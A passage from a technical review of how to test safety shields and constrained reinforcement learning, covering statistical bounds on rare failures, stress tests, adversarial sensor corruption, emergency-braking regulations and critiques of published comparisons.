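If a policy overshoots with probability p on each run, the chance of no overshoot in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without overshoot, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. For 1,000 such runs, the bound is about 0.3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without overshoot. At 12 s each, that is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous driving.

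Each overshoot during the test raises the requirement.

| Overshoots in the test | 95% upper bound after 1,000 runs | Runs needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 630,000 |
| 3 | 0.77% | 775,000 |

The tester should set the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will usually get a good result. If the developer changes the policy after an overshoot, the count restarts from zero.

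The runs also have to be independent samples of the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. A deterministic simulator that always starts the vehicle at 100 m with the same brakes will repeat the same run, so 1,000 runs provide no more evidence than one. Runs on dry roads provide no evidence about how the vehicle will perform on ice.

Comparing two policies that rarely overshoot takes many runs. If one policy overshoots in 0.1% of runs and another in 0.2%, 10,000 runs of each will produce about 10 overshoots for the first and 20 for the second. A standard significance test would detect this difference less than half the time.

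### Variation between training seeds

Two agents trained with the same algorithm and settings can behave differently because they started from different random seeds. If S seeds each produce one policy and the tester runs each policy E times, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_seed/S + σ²_run/(S·E),

where σ_seed is the spread between policies and σ_run is the spread between runs of one policy. More runs per policy shrink only the second term. For example, if nine policies never overshoot and the tenth overshoots in 5% of runs, the average is 0.5% with a standard error of about 0.5%, however often the tester runs each policy.

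The right number of seeds depends on the claim. An operator deploying one particular policy can test that policy alone. A claim about the training method needs many seeds, because each seed gives only one sample of the policies the method produces. If ten seeds each pass 100 clean runs, the 1,000 runs do not show that the next trained policy will overshoot in fewer than 0.3% of runs. Even if all ten policies are truly safe, up to 26% of future seeds could still produce an unsafe one, at 95% confidence. Hamilton and colleagues cite advice to use at least five seeds, but five safe policies would leave this bound at 45%, and getting it below 5% would take 59.

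Choosing the best of several policies can also make its overshoot rate look lower than it is. Suppose ten policies each overshoot in 1% of runs and the tester runs each one 100 times. The chance that at least one of them shows no overshoot is about 99%. The chosen policy therefore needs a fresh test before anyone quotes its overshoot rate.

### Rare-event sampling

Testers can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on the conditions that cause overshoot. Suppose the braking rate is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s². A policy that leaves enough room to stop at 4 m/s² overshoots only when the braking rate is more than four standard deviations below the mean, which happens in about 3.2 runs per 100,000. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 3.2 million ordinary runs. As *Safe cross-entropy-based importance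 sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) explains, the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability.

Importance sampling draws the conditions from a different distribution and corrects for the change afterwards. Here the tester could centre the braking rate on 4 m/s², so that about half of the runs overshoot. Each overshoot then counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

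where p is the probability density of the braking rate x in real operation and q is its density in the test. An overshoot with brakes at almost exactly 4 m/s² has a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The estimated overshoot rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs, and about 450 runs now give the same precision as 3.2 million.

This example is unusually easy, because only one variable matters and the tester knows which of its values are dangerous. In harder problems, an algorithm has to find a good q. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the common approach of guiding the search with a fast, approximate model of the simulator. In the numerical examples of *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), an adaptive method accurately estimated failure probabilities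 from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000 with relatively small samples.

The main danger is that q hardly covers one cause of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling* warns that estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. In the running example, suppose the position sensor is also wrong by 10 m in one run out of 10,000. This would cause about three times as many overshoots as weak brakes do, but 450 runs aimed at weak brakes would probably include no sensor errors. The tester should therefore draw some runs from every known type of fault and some from ordinary operation.

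The estimate also depends on p, the assumed distribution of real conditions. If the brakes partly fail more often than a normal distribution implies, the estimated rate will be too low, however carefully the tester samples. Some methods search for failures without estimating their probability. They are useful for finding bugs, but *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that they usually cover a limited part of the conditions that cause failure. The paper proposes an importance-sampling estimator whose error bound holds for a finite number of runs.

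### Unfair comparisons in published papers

When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on safe reinforcement learning from the original code, they found comparisons set up in ways that favoured the safe method. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Their introduction doesn't name the studies or say how many they tried, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is.

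Some papers gave the safe agents easier starting states. For example, suppose a shielded vehicle always starts at rest 100 m from the line, while an unshielded one starts at random positions and speeds, a tenth of which leave too little room to stop. The unshielded agent will then overshoot in at least 10% of runs, whatever it learns. A shielded agent has to start inside the shield's safe set, so it is reasonable to restrict its starting states, but a fair comparison would apply the same restriction to both agents.

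Other papers let the simulation continue after a crash. Only the unsafe agents crashed, so only they had to learn, on top of the original task, what to do in a situation from which no real vehicle could recover. Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending the run at such an event. A run can reasonably continue after a violation from which the machine can recover, such as exceeding a speed limit.

Papers also tuned the settings of the safe method and left the ordinary method at its defaults. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tuning attempts. Hamilton and colleagues used published settings for everything. This avoids favouring one's own method but doesn't make the comparison equal, and their SAC agents hardly learned to dock.

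Many papers showed results from a single seed, which lets researchers report only their best run. A reader can check in a few minutes whether a paper used a single seed and whether the starting states differed. Unequal tuning is harder to spot unless the paper lists every setting the researchers tried.

### Stress tests and the assumptions they break

A stress test exposes the shield to worse conditions than its model allows for. The table is for a vehicle that follows the fastest run, with a shield that relies on 5 m/s² of braking and has no margin. The vehicle begins braking at 16.9 m/s, 28.6 m before the line.

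| Stress | Example | Speed at the line | Shield assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker brakes | 4.5 m/s² | 5.3 m/s | The minimum braking rate |
| Heavier load | 20% more mass, same brake force | 6.9 m/s | The mass used to calculate that rate |
| Slope | 5% downhill | 5.3 m/s | The minimum braking rate and the maximum acceleration |
| Delay | Brakes respond 0.3 s late | 7.1 m/s | Commands take effect at once |
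| Sensor noise | True speed 3% above the reading | 4.2 m/s | Readings are accurate, or the margin covers their errors |
| Corrupted observations | Every reading places the vehicle 2 m too far from the line | 4.5 m/s | Sensor errors are random and within a known range |

The tester should increase one stress at a time and record the level at which the vehicle first crosses the line. The meaning of an overshoot depends on whether the stress is within the range the shield assumes. If a shield allows for braking as weak as 4 m/s², an overshoot at 4.5 m/s² points to a mistake in the model or the code. Below 4 m/s², overshoot is expected, and it quickly becomes serious for a vehicle that uses all the room this shield allows. Such a vehicle crosses the line at 2.6 m/s with braking of 3.9 m/s² and at 5.8 m/s with braking of 3.5 m/s².

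The next step is to combine stresses, because it is ordinary for a heavily loaded train to run on a wet downhill track. With 4.5 m/s² of braking, a 5% downhill slope and a 0.3 s delay, the vehicle in the table would cross the line at about 10 m/s.

### Published tests with noisy actions

Researchers more often add random noise to the agent's actions than weaken the brakes. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested a method in which a recovery controller intervenes during training, and retrained the agent on the half-cheetah with different amounts of noise.

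| Standard deviation of the noise | Average reward | Average number of falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

The first three rows average ten seeds. The number of falls varied so much between seeds that the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The method failed at 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery controller's actions. The paper leaves this setting out of its table as a known failure outside the method's intended range. That row is the most useful one for an assessor because it shows roughly where the fallback stops working. The agents trained with the noise, so the experiment doesn't show how a finished policy would cope with an unexpected disturbance.

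*EpiFlow* (2026) did test finished policies trained on recorded data. It added noise of 5%, 10% and 20% of the largest possible action to a boat-navigation task and velocity tasks with the half-cheetah and ant, using 100 runs per setting and five seeds. Costs rose only mildly under small and moderate noise. This is encouraging, but stopping at a line leaves less room for error than the velocity tasks do.

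Noise that changes at every step is also a mild test for a braking system, because the errors partly cancel. If the vehicle's braking on each of its seven steps is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², its stopping distance varies by about 2.5 m, but brakes that are 1 m/s² too weak on every step add 7.1 m to it.

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, covers a wider range of problems. It tests 44 configurations that each isolate one kind of change, and a further set of nine that includes several changes at once. For some tests, it plots each algorithm's safety success rate against its performance, so a reader can see whether an algorithm is safe only because it does little. However, those plots use three training seeds, and even if all three policies were safe, up to 63% of future seeds could produce an unsafe one.

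### A train shield that let signals pass unseen

None of these tests covers a vehicle that fails to detect the line. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) simulated a train that had to cross a small shunting yard and obey its signals. A neural network searched for the signals in images from real videos of the track. A conventional, formally modelled controller drove the train, so only the perception system was learned.

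The researchers added two safeguards. The first, a shield, used a map of the signals. It ignored detections where the map showed no signal, and stopped the train if the network detected no signal where the map showed one. The second, a certificate checker, used classical image processing to confirm each detection and rejected those it couldn't confirm. In one variant, the checker did not check stop signals, so that it could not wrongly reject them.

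Each setup was simulated 500 times, and a run counted as safe if no situation arose in which an accident might occur. Distances are in the model's own units.

| Setup | Safe runs | Average distance | False detections, total | Correct detections, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | – |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
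| Shield, with checker except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

In every run of the unprotected train, the network soon detected a stop signal that wasn't there, and the train stopped. It was perfectly safe because it barely moved. Gruteser and colleagues measured distance because a train can be safe without getting anywhere.

Adding the checker to the shield more than doubled the share of unsafe runs, from 17.2% to 37%. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones. These rejections were dangerous when the network had correctly seen a signal that allowed the train to proceed and the signal then changed back to stop. The shield's rule had already been met, so the shield no longer protected the train, and if the checker rejected the new stop signal, the train drove past it. Leaving stop signals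 out of the check brought the share of unsafe runs back to about the level of the shield alone, and the remaining difference of 2.4 percentage points could be chance.

The shield still failed in 17.2% of runs without any checker, because the network sometimes missed a signal. The map gave the shield the signals' locations but not what they currently showed. A stricter shield could require a fresh sighting of a proceed signal until the train had passed it, but this would cause more unnecessary stops.

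These percentages don't predict accident rates on a real railway, because the simulation picked images at random to match the train's position and, at each step, had a 25% chance of changing something in the yard instead of moving the train. The study is better evidence of how safeguards can interfere with each other, a problem that testing the shield and the checker separately would not have revealed.

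### Deliberately corrupted observations

Sensor readings can also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) studies robust agents using a model of this tampering called a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the machine is in state s, an adversary gives the agent a false observation s̃. The agent chooses its action from s̃, but the machine moves according to s. If the vehicle is at 72 m and the reading is 70 m, the agent brakes as if the line were 2 m farther away than it is.

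Random noise is a poor substitute for this test. A random error of up to 2 m often makes the line seem closer, which is harmless, and averaging several readings removes much of the remaining error. An attacker can push every reading in the dangerous direction, and averaging does not remove that error.

Controllers trained under a safety constraint can still be vulnerable to attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) compared deliberate perturbations with random ones and with no attack. It reports that an attacker without access to the controllers' internal workings could cause safety violations. The only target-specific information the attacker used was a set of recordings of the controller's normal, safe behaviour, so keeping its code and network secret is not enough protection.

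A shield helps only if its information is reliable. If it reads the same corrupted sensor as the agent, both will make the same mistake. Giving the shield a separate sensor, or placing a fixed beacon beside the track, makes a shared error less likely. The shield can also check whether successive positions agree with the measured speed, which catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow drift. An extra margin can cover the remaining error only if the designer can limit its size. If that limit is 2 m, a 2 m margin is enough and adds only about 0.12 s to the fastest run.

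### Official tests for automatic emergency braking

Regulators test whole cars on a track, whether or not their software uses learning. The main American rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, set out in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In the collision tests, a car passes if it gives a warning and then avoids all contact.

| Test | Speed of the test car | Other conditions |
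|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 10–80 km/h | Also 70–100 km/h with some braking by the driver |
| Slower car ahead | 40–80 km/h | The car ahead drives at 20 km/h; also 70–100 km/h with some braking by the driver |
| Braking car ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | Both cars start at the same speed, 12–40 m apart, and the one ahead brakes at 0.3–0.5 g |
| Pedestrian | 10–65 km/h, depending on the scenario | Crossing, standing or walking along the road; some tests take place in darkness |
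| False alarm | 80 km/h | The car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars |

In the false-alarm tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking to whatever the driver applies. This is similar to measuring a shield's unnecessary interventions, and it means that a car that brakes for everything cannot pass.

The test conditions are close to ideal. The track is dry, with a slope of at most 1% and a peak friction coefficient of 1.02. The sensors are clean, and the people and equipment on board weigh no more than 277 kg. The test therefore leaves out most of the stresses in the earlier table. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h starts braking 30 m before a stationary one. If it can brake at 9 m/s² on the test track, it stops with 2.6 m to spare. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it would hit the other car at about 64 km/h.

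The compliance date is uncertain. The rule applies to most vehicles built from September 2029, but on November 24, 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed delaying this to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. The car industry has also challenged the rule in court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the case had been on hold since February 2025.

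Many other countries use UN Regulation No. 152. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft, *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), reproduces it. The regulation covers collisions with cars, pedestrians and bicycles, mainly in cities, and aims to avoid them or make them less severe. To count as a dry road with good grip, a surface must allow the car to brake at 9 m/s², or at its design maximum if that is lower. The regulation states that cars cannot achieve the required performance in all weather, road and traffic conditions. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) changed the number of test runs and how testers assess failures, to make the procedure more robust.

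Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system optimised for a few test points can score well and still perform worse when the test changes in small, realistic ways. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, therefore tests many more combinations in its 2026 rating. For a car ahead that brakes, the rating previously had four test cases and now has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact.

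In the rating for frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the score comes from a standard range of tests, 10% from an extended range and 10% from "robustness layers". The extended range changes only speeds and the point of impact, according to Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions*. Robustness layers add complications to a standard test, and a working draft of the scheme lists night, low sun, rain, fog and dirt among them. For layers that concern decisions and control, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the prediction with randomly chosen tests. A layer fails if the car does worse than predicted.

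Random selection makes it harder to tune a car to the test, but a car can still earn about 80% of these scores without any credit for robustness. There are also too few track tests to measure rare failures. Even 100 runs without a collision under identical rules would leave an upper bound of 3% on the collision rate. Track tests are therefore better at exposing a consistent weakness, such as poor detection at night.

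## What direct comparisons of shields and constrained learning show

Several recent studies train shielded agents and constrained learners on the same task. In most of them, the shield starts with information that the constrained learner has to discover, so part of any difference in violations comes from that information. Some difference is likely even without this advantage because, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Lagrangian learner can violate its constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

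### A shield that learns how the machine moves

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield that learns the equations of motion from data. Gaussian processes predict how each state variable will change in one step and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. Before each action, the shield predicts what will happen if the agent takes it and a backup controller then acts for up to N steps. The shield allows the action if the predicted range stays within the limits throughout and ends inside a known control invariant set; otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

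For the vehicle and the line, the backup would be full braking. If μ_t is the predicted position after t steps and σ_t is its standard deviation, the shield would require

μ_t + zσ_t ≤ 100 for t = 1, …, N,

with the vehicle at a standstill by step N. The default z is 3.82. Suppose the model predicts a stop 3 m short of the line. If σ is 0.5 m, the required margin is 1.9 m and the shield allows the action. If σ is 1 m, the margin is 3.8 m and the vehicle brakes.

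The check fails if the model's error estimate is too low. If the estimated σ is 0.5 m but the true σ is 2 m, the 3 m gap covers only 1.5 standard deviations, and the vehicle would overshoot about 7% of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli report that this causes temporary violations early in training, but they show the violations only as curves.

The designer still has to supply the backup controller and the invariant set. In the experiments, the researchers computed both from the known equations or from a simulator, so the shield needed prior knowledge beyond its learned model. The check was also too slow for a vehicle that acts every 0.5 s. On a pole-balancing task, it took 0.7 s with a five-step recovery and 1.7 s with a 20-step recovery.

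### Results against CPO and PPO-Lagrangian

Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on ten tasks, with five seeds each. The two constrained learners had no model and a cost limit of 0.01. The table shows results for seven of the tasks, with the average return and the share of runs without a violation at the end of training.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
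|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200, 100% | 200, 100% | 188, 91% |
| The same, with a target speed | 31, 100% | 152, 98% | 171, 81% |
| Driving out of a valley | 91, 100% | −30, 99.5% | 73, 88% |
| Obstacle on the direct path | 23, 100% | 15, 94% | 34, 0% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.9, 97% | 22.9, 0% |
| The same in two dimensions | 23.9, 100% | 24.0, 97% | 24.1, 7% |
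| Hopper | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

CPO got higher returns than the shielded agent on five of the ten tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on six, nearly always with some violations. The biggest gap was on the pole task with a target speed. Two older shields that used the exact dynamics got returns of only 43 and 65 there, so the learned model was probably not the main reason for the shielded agent's low return.

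The road tasks are the most similar to the velocity tasks, but their returns do not measure speed. On the one-dimensional road, an agent gets 20 points for arriving and about 3 for progress, however long it takes. The shielded agent arrived without exceeding the speed limit, but it may have driven far below it.

On the hopper, the invariant set was so small that the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable. It intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The perfect safety record belongs to the backup controller and is not evidence that the learned policy is safe.

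After training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield. The agent had trained on runs simulated with the Gaussian-process model. A violation ended the run and stopped its rewards, but brought no further penalty.

PPO-Lagrangian violated the constraint in every run on four tasks, despite the limit of 0.01. On the road, arriving one step sooner was worth at most about 0.2 discounted points, while the multiplier started at 10 points per violation and should not have fallen, so the agent should never have gained by speeding. The agent therefore had not solved its constrained problem, and its results are weak evidence about what constrained learning can achieve. The paper lists one set of multiplier settings and describes no search for better ones.

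Such settings can matter a great deal. In *RECREG*, their later study of recovery shields, Goodall and Belardinelli started the multiplier at 10 or 100 and capped it at 100, so a multiplier that started at 100 could not rise.

The learning algorithms also differed. The shielded agent learned from simulated runs, while the constrained learners used only real ones. The shielded agent learned the pole task more than ten times faster, but this advantage came from the model and would probably have appeared without the shield.

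### CAPSULE on the velocity tasks

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, tested a learned barrier function on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah velocity tasks. Before training the agent, they fitted a group of neural networks to a million recorded transitions. The networks predict the next state ŝ and its standard deviation σ. The shield then looks for the smallest correction that satisfies

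h(ŝ − pσ) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) − ε,

where h is positive in safe states, p sets the safety margin, and α limits how fast h may shrink. The slack ε is zero if some action meets the condition. If none does, the shield accepts a small violation instead of failing to produce an action. A further network learns to imitate past corrections, so that the shield has less to do.

Narava and colleagues compared CAPSULE with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, another constrained policy-gradient method. They set the cost limits of these three methods to zero, which removes one common source of unfairness. All methods trained for a million steps with five seeds. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on all three robots, with returns that the paper calls comparable. TRPO-Lagrangian had higher returns on the hopper and walker but violated the limit more often. The paper gives these results as graphs of test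 episodes, which don't show violations during training or how often the shield intervened.

Counting the recorded transitions, CAPSULE had twice as much data as the constrained learners. The paper's violation counts exclude any that occurred while those transitions were being collected. A million steps is also a short training run for a cost limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues trained their CPO agents for 20 million steps, and those agents rarely broke such a limit on the hopper and swimmer.

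The safety margin has two problems as printed. For a speed limit, the natural choice of h is the limit minus the speed, so the margin pσ should be added to the predicted speed. The formula subtracts it, which makes the action look safer. With the half-cheetah's limit of 3.21 m/s, a prediction of 3.1 m/s and a margin of 0.2 m/s, the check would use 2.9 m/s, although the speed could reach 3.3 m/s. The formula also averages the noise that each network predicts but leaves out the disagreement between networks, which is often the best sign that the robot is in an unfamiliar state.

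The experiments never remove the barrier, the imitating network or the recorded data, so it is unclear which of them reduced the violations.

### A navigation shield that adjusts itself

Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive a simulated wheeled robot to as many goals as possible among randomly placed pillars and walls. The shield uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first. The quantity it minimises includes a term ω/distance for each of four nearby obstacles. A second learning agent, the supervisor, adjusts the weights ω and how closely the robot follows the first agent's commands.

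The experiments covered three environments of increasing difficulty, with a million training steps and three seeds.

| Method | Collisions during training | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without a constraint | Many | Most in every environment |
| SAC with a Lagrangian or PID multiplier | Fewer than plain SAC | Fewer than plain SAC |
| Fixed MPC shield | None | Fewest in the two harder environments |
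| Dynamic MPC shield | Nearly none | More than the fixed shield |

Some of the comparison methods reached 200 collisions, or one every 17 minutes at the robot's five steps per second. Relaxing the fixed shield let the robot reach more goals while adding very few collisions. But the dynamic shield cannot guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles, because they are only terms in a weighted sum.

The main score was the number of goals divided by the number of collisions. Dawood and colleagues counted zero collisions as one to avoid dividing by zero. A robot with 1,000 goals therefore gets the same score whether it has no collisions or one, even though that difference matters most for a train or a car.

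Both shields used knowledge of how the robot's position responds to commands, which the constrained learners lacked. The supervisor was also carefully tuned, with more frequent training than the task agent and extra copies of each collision in its memory. The paper describes no similar effort for the constrained learners. It also does not give their cost limit, so readers cannot tell whether they exceeded the limit or were allowed that many collisions.

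### Shielding whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful tuning of a constrained learner. Its agent crosses a grid city and must avoid pedestrians and, on the larger map, a military zone. The agent chooses between "options", manoeuvres of several steps that each take it to the next junction in one direction. On the smaller map, it has a kind of inertia. With probability 0.3, it repeats its previous move whatever it has chosen, so turning away just before reaching a pedestrian may fail.

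A critic learns the probability that a whole option will finish safely. The shield multiplies the agent's preference for each option by this probability and rescales the results:

Π⁺(o|s) = P(safe|s, o)·Π(o|s) / Σ P(safe|s, o′)·Π(o′|s).

The shield rules out an option that is certain to be unsafe but only makes a risky one less likely. If an unshielded agent would pick a fully safe option 10% of the time and an option with only a 10% chance of being safe the other 90%, the shielded agent still picks the risky option 47% of the time.

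Ascari and colleagues compared the shield with fixed penalties and a Lagrangian learner that used the same options. They tried six penalties from 0.1 to 1 point, with five seeds each. On the large map, none of the penalised agents learned to reach the goal, and each still had about 140 violations. For the Lagrangian learner, they tried 16 combinations of cost limit (including zero) and multiplier step size on each map, with three seeds. The table shows results for the large map at a limit of 0.05.

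| Multiplier step size | Average return | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 773 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 339 |
| 0.15 | 0.00 | 211 |

A return of 0.6 means the agent usually reached the goal in about 100 steps. With a faster multiplier, the agent had fewer violations but mostly stopped reaching the goal. This is the parked vehicle problem again, and it occurs here because the multiplier rises before the agent has found the goal. Changing the cost limit had less effect than changing the step size.

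The final comparison used the best Lagrangian settings that still solved the task, with ten seeds and 500,000 steps. On the large map, the option shield had 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method when its critic learned alongside the agent, and almost none when the critic was trained beforehand. On the map with inertia, the reductions were 80% and 99%, respectively. Returns were similar.

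If the Lagrangian learner's total on the large map was close to the 773 in the tuning runs, the shielded agent without pretraining had about 130. The penalised agents had about as many, but the shielded agent also solved the task.

On the map with inertia, the option shield had 75% fewer violations than an ordinary one-step shield and 80% fewer than the Lagrangian learner. The one-step shield must therefore have had only about 20% fewer violations than the Lagrangian learner. A shield can lose most of its advantage when its lookahead is shorter than the stopping distance.

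The shields still had better information than the learning agent. They had correct safety rules and error-free readings of the four neighbouring cells, while the agent observed only its coordinates and whether it was school time. The violation totals also cover only the main training run, and no count is given for violations while collecting the critic's pretraining data. The version that learned during the run is therefore the fairer comparison.

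### A constraint in training and a shield in deployment

The two methods can also work together, and in the running example they protect against different faults. Suppose constrained training has taught the agent to leave enough room to brake at 4 m/s², while the shield assumes 5 m/s². The table gives the calculated speed at the line.

| Fault | Neither | Cautious agent only | Shield only | Both |
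|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 7.6 m/s | Stops in time | About 7.5 m/s | Stops in time |
| Agent demands full throttle throughout | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| Both faults | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | About 7.5 m/s | About 7.5 m/s |

An experiment on a combined system should therefore remove each part in turn and test it against more than one fault. Few do. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, come closest. Their agent adds corrections to a conventional controller for a simulated robot arm, which has to follow a moving target. A learned Lyapunov function V measures how far the arm is from where it should be, and the condition

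dV/dt + αV ≤ 0

requires V to shrink at a minimum rate. During training, a Lagrange multiplier penalises violations of this condition. A shield also projects each command onto the commands that satisfy it.

The table shows one trained agent's tracking error, averaged over five test seeds, on a two-joint arm with a 0.4 kg payload.

| Setup | Error, normal friction | Error, high friction |
|---|---|---|
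| Conventional controller alone | 0.417 rad | 0.398 rad |
| Learned corrections without the shield | 0.397 rad | 0.327 rad |
| With a shield based on a standard Lyapunov function | 0.397 rad | 0.327 rad |
| With a shield based on the learned function | 0.247 rad | 0.304 rad |
| The same, with an extra safety margin | 0.443 rad | 0.452 rad |

Removing the learned shield raised tracking error by 61% at normal friction and 8% at high friction. The comparison did not include an agent trained without the constraint. An earlier agent was trained without it, but on a different range of payloads, so the constraint's effect remains unknown. The study measured tracking error instead of violations of a physical limit, and a smaller error is only indirect evidence of less overshoot.

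At one setting, the shielded system failed badly. With no payload and normal friction, its average error was 22 rad, more than three full turns, against 0.5 rad for the conventional controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this partly to the projection formula, which changes the command by

−(excess/‖b‖²)·b,

where b is the effect of the command on dV/dt and the excess is the amount by which the condition fails. With a single control, b = 0.01 and an excess of 0.1, the correction is already 10 units. Where commands hardly affect V, a tiny numerical error can therefore become a violent movement. Switching the shield off in those states helped but did not cure the problem.

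On a seven-joint arm, the shield changed about 36% of the commands from an agent trained from scratch. When training resumed from an earlier agent, the share stayed near 70% with every reward the researchers tried. The constraint had therefore not taught the agent to manage without the shield. In the spacecraft experiments of Hamilton and colleagues, by contrast, agents trained with a speeding penalty and no shield mostly kept to the speed limit on their own.

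*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one component more cleanly by switching off the training of a learned backup policy, keeping the rest of the method the same, and comparing the results. It also trains CPO and SAC-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero. Switching components off in this way would also work for a combined system, with four versions of the agent: constraint only, shield only, both and neither.

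### The methods side by side

The table includes only what the experiments reported. Its rows come from different tasks, so the violation counts are comparable only within a study.

| Method | Model or data needed | Violations in training | Violations after training | Loss of speed or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shield | Backup controller and invariant set; learns the dynamics | Some early on, no totals | None with the shield; unsafe without it | Less reward than CPO on 5 of 10 tasks; speed not measured |
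| CPO, same study | None | No totals | 0–10% of runs | Varied by task |
| PPO-Lagrangian, same study | None | No totals | 0–100% of runs | Varied by task |
| CAPSULE | A million recorded transitions | Not reported | Fewer than three constrained learners | Less reward than TRPO-Lagrangian on two robots |
| Fixed MPC shield | Robot's equations of motion | None | Not reported | Fewest goals in the harder environments |
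| Dynamic MPC shield | Robot's equations of motion | Nearly none | Not reported | Fewer goals than plain SAC |
| SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID, same study | None | More than either shield | Not reported | Fewer goals than plain SAC |
| Option shield, critic trained beforehand | Safety rules, sensors for neighbouring cells, earlier data | Nearly none, excluding pretraining | Not reported separately | Little or none |
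| Option shield, critic trained during the run | Safety rules and sensors for neighbouring cells | 80–83% fewer than the Lagrangian learner | Not reported separately | Little or none |
| Lagrangian learner with options | The same options, no safety rules | About 770 and 80 on the two maps, in tuning | Not reported separately | Little or none at the chosen settings |
| Learned Lyapunov shield with a training constraint | Arm's equations of motion, partly learned | No count of limit violations | No count of limit violations | Speed not measured |
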